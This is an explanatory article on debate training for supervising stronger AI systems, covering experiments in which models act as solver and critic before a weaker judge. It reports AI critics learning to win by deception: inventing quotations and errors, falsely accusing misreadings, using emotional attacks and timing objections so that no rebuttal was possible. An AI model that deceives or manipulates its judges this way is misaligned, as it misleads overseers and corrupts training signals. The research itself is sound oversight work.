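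The word limit also restricts honest criticism. Bob may be able to point out a wrong formula in 100 words, but a subtle error can take longer to explain, especially to a judge weaker than both debaters. If he runs out of words, the judge may accept a wrong solution, and training will then reward Alice for it.

The researchers also tried stopping Alice's training and using the correct answers to score Bob. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying correctly whether Alice's answer was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

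### When false objections still improve the answers

Bob relied more on false objections when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. His valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

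Letting Alice reply to Bob helped the weak judge stay reliable for longer and brought her accuracy close to what she achieved with the normal judge and no reply. Both versions with the weak judge were debates, so the lower learning rate is less likely to explain this improvement. Alice did not argue especially well in her replies, which used capital letters and made accusations against Bob. With the normal judge, letting her reply made no difference.

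In another team's training runs, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned solutions in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The proposed solutions still became more accurate. The team has suggested heavily penalising a critic whenever the other debater shows that an objection is spurious, a kind of lose-if-caught rule for critics.

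Alice can improve even when the judge is often wrong, because her training depends on correct answers winning more often than wrong ones. Suppose an aggressive critic gets the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. A rejection then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so someone who started at even odds should be 54% sure that a rejected solution is wrong. But Alice wins 20% of debates when she is right and 5% when she is wrong, so training would still favour correct answers.

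Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told both debaters to mislead the weakened judge. Alice soon ignored the instruction to give wrong answers, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors. The judge became less reliable than with the ordinary prompts, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same.

### Whether the critic needs training

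In early experiments, Kenton and colleagues also used critics they didn't train. These did no better than having no critic, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026).

The experiment imitated training by generating many responses and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each of 28 questions on programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge, a weaker model called Qwen3.6-35B, read each critique and estimated the chance that the solution was correct. Selecting the most damaging critiques stood in for training the critic, and selecting the solutions that held up best against those critiques stood in for training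 the solver.

Adding an ordinary critic generally led to more accurate solutions than using the judge alone. Selecting the most damaging critiques improved accuracy almost no further on average. Arcadia Alignment considers this second result inconclusive, because the estimates became noisier as the selection got stronger, and a trained critic might matter only after the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one. Selecting responses separately for each question also can't show whether a critic would learn tricks that work on every question, as Bob did in the real training runs.

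Stronger critiques did help on some programming questions, when the critic could work out an example where the program failed. In one question, a walker starts at the centre of several paths and moves at random, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. For two paths with one point each, the program's formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic checked this case and wrongly accepted 6 as correct, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct.

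A stronger critique said that the right number was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the right number is 5. The walker reaches one point on the first move. Each attempt to reach the other takes two moves, back to the centre and out again, and the walker needs two attempts on average. So the program was wrong, but the critic won with a false calculation. The judge could answer with only one word, so it had little chance to check either figure.

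A critic's own mistakes could also weaken a sound objection. To save money, the group had turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning, so a critic would often announce several supposed flaws and then reject them before finding a real one. By then, the judge would be very suspicious of anything the critic said.

Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections the judge can test, such as a worked counterexample, rather than for disagreement in general. They also suggest testing the critic and the judge on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, and using debate only where the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The walker example shows that someone still has to do the arithmetic when a critic offers a counterexample.

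### The comparison nobody has run

None of these training runs compared belief-based judging with a lose-if-caught rule, and no other published run seems to have done so. Kenton and colleagues showed that debate training can work on competition mathematics when the judge decides on the final answer. They didn't test whether Alice would have learned more, or become more honest, if she had lost the debate whenever one of her falsehoods was exposed. Guan and Hou trained agents on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers, but they used the rewards from prover-estimator debate.

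Theory doesn't settle what happens when models are trained on debate verdicts either. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the classic result that the answers a judge could check through debate are the answers to all problems in PSPACE, if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The paper points out that designers also need a training process that teaches a model to find those answers, and argues that research on supervising stronger AI systems should focus on learning.

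The accuracy figures would also not show the main benefit that Demski and others hoped to get from punishing lies. Kenton and colleagues measured how often Alice's final answer was correct, but not how many false statements her solutions contained.

A direct comparison could train two copies of the same model with the same judge and word limit. In one run, Alice would win if her final answer was correct. In the other, she would lose if Bob proved that anything she had said was false. The researchers could compare how often her answers were correct, how many false statements she made, and how many of Bob's objections were material. They could start with mathematics, where they can check both the steps and the answers. The result might not carry over to tasks that depend on value judgements, where Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive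 writing.
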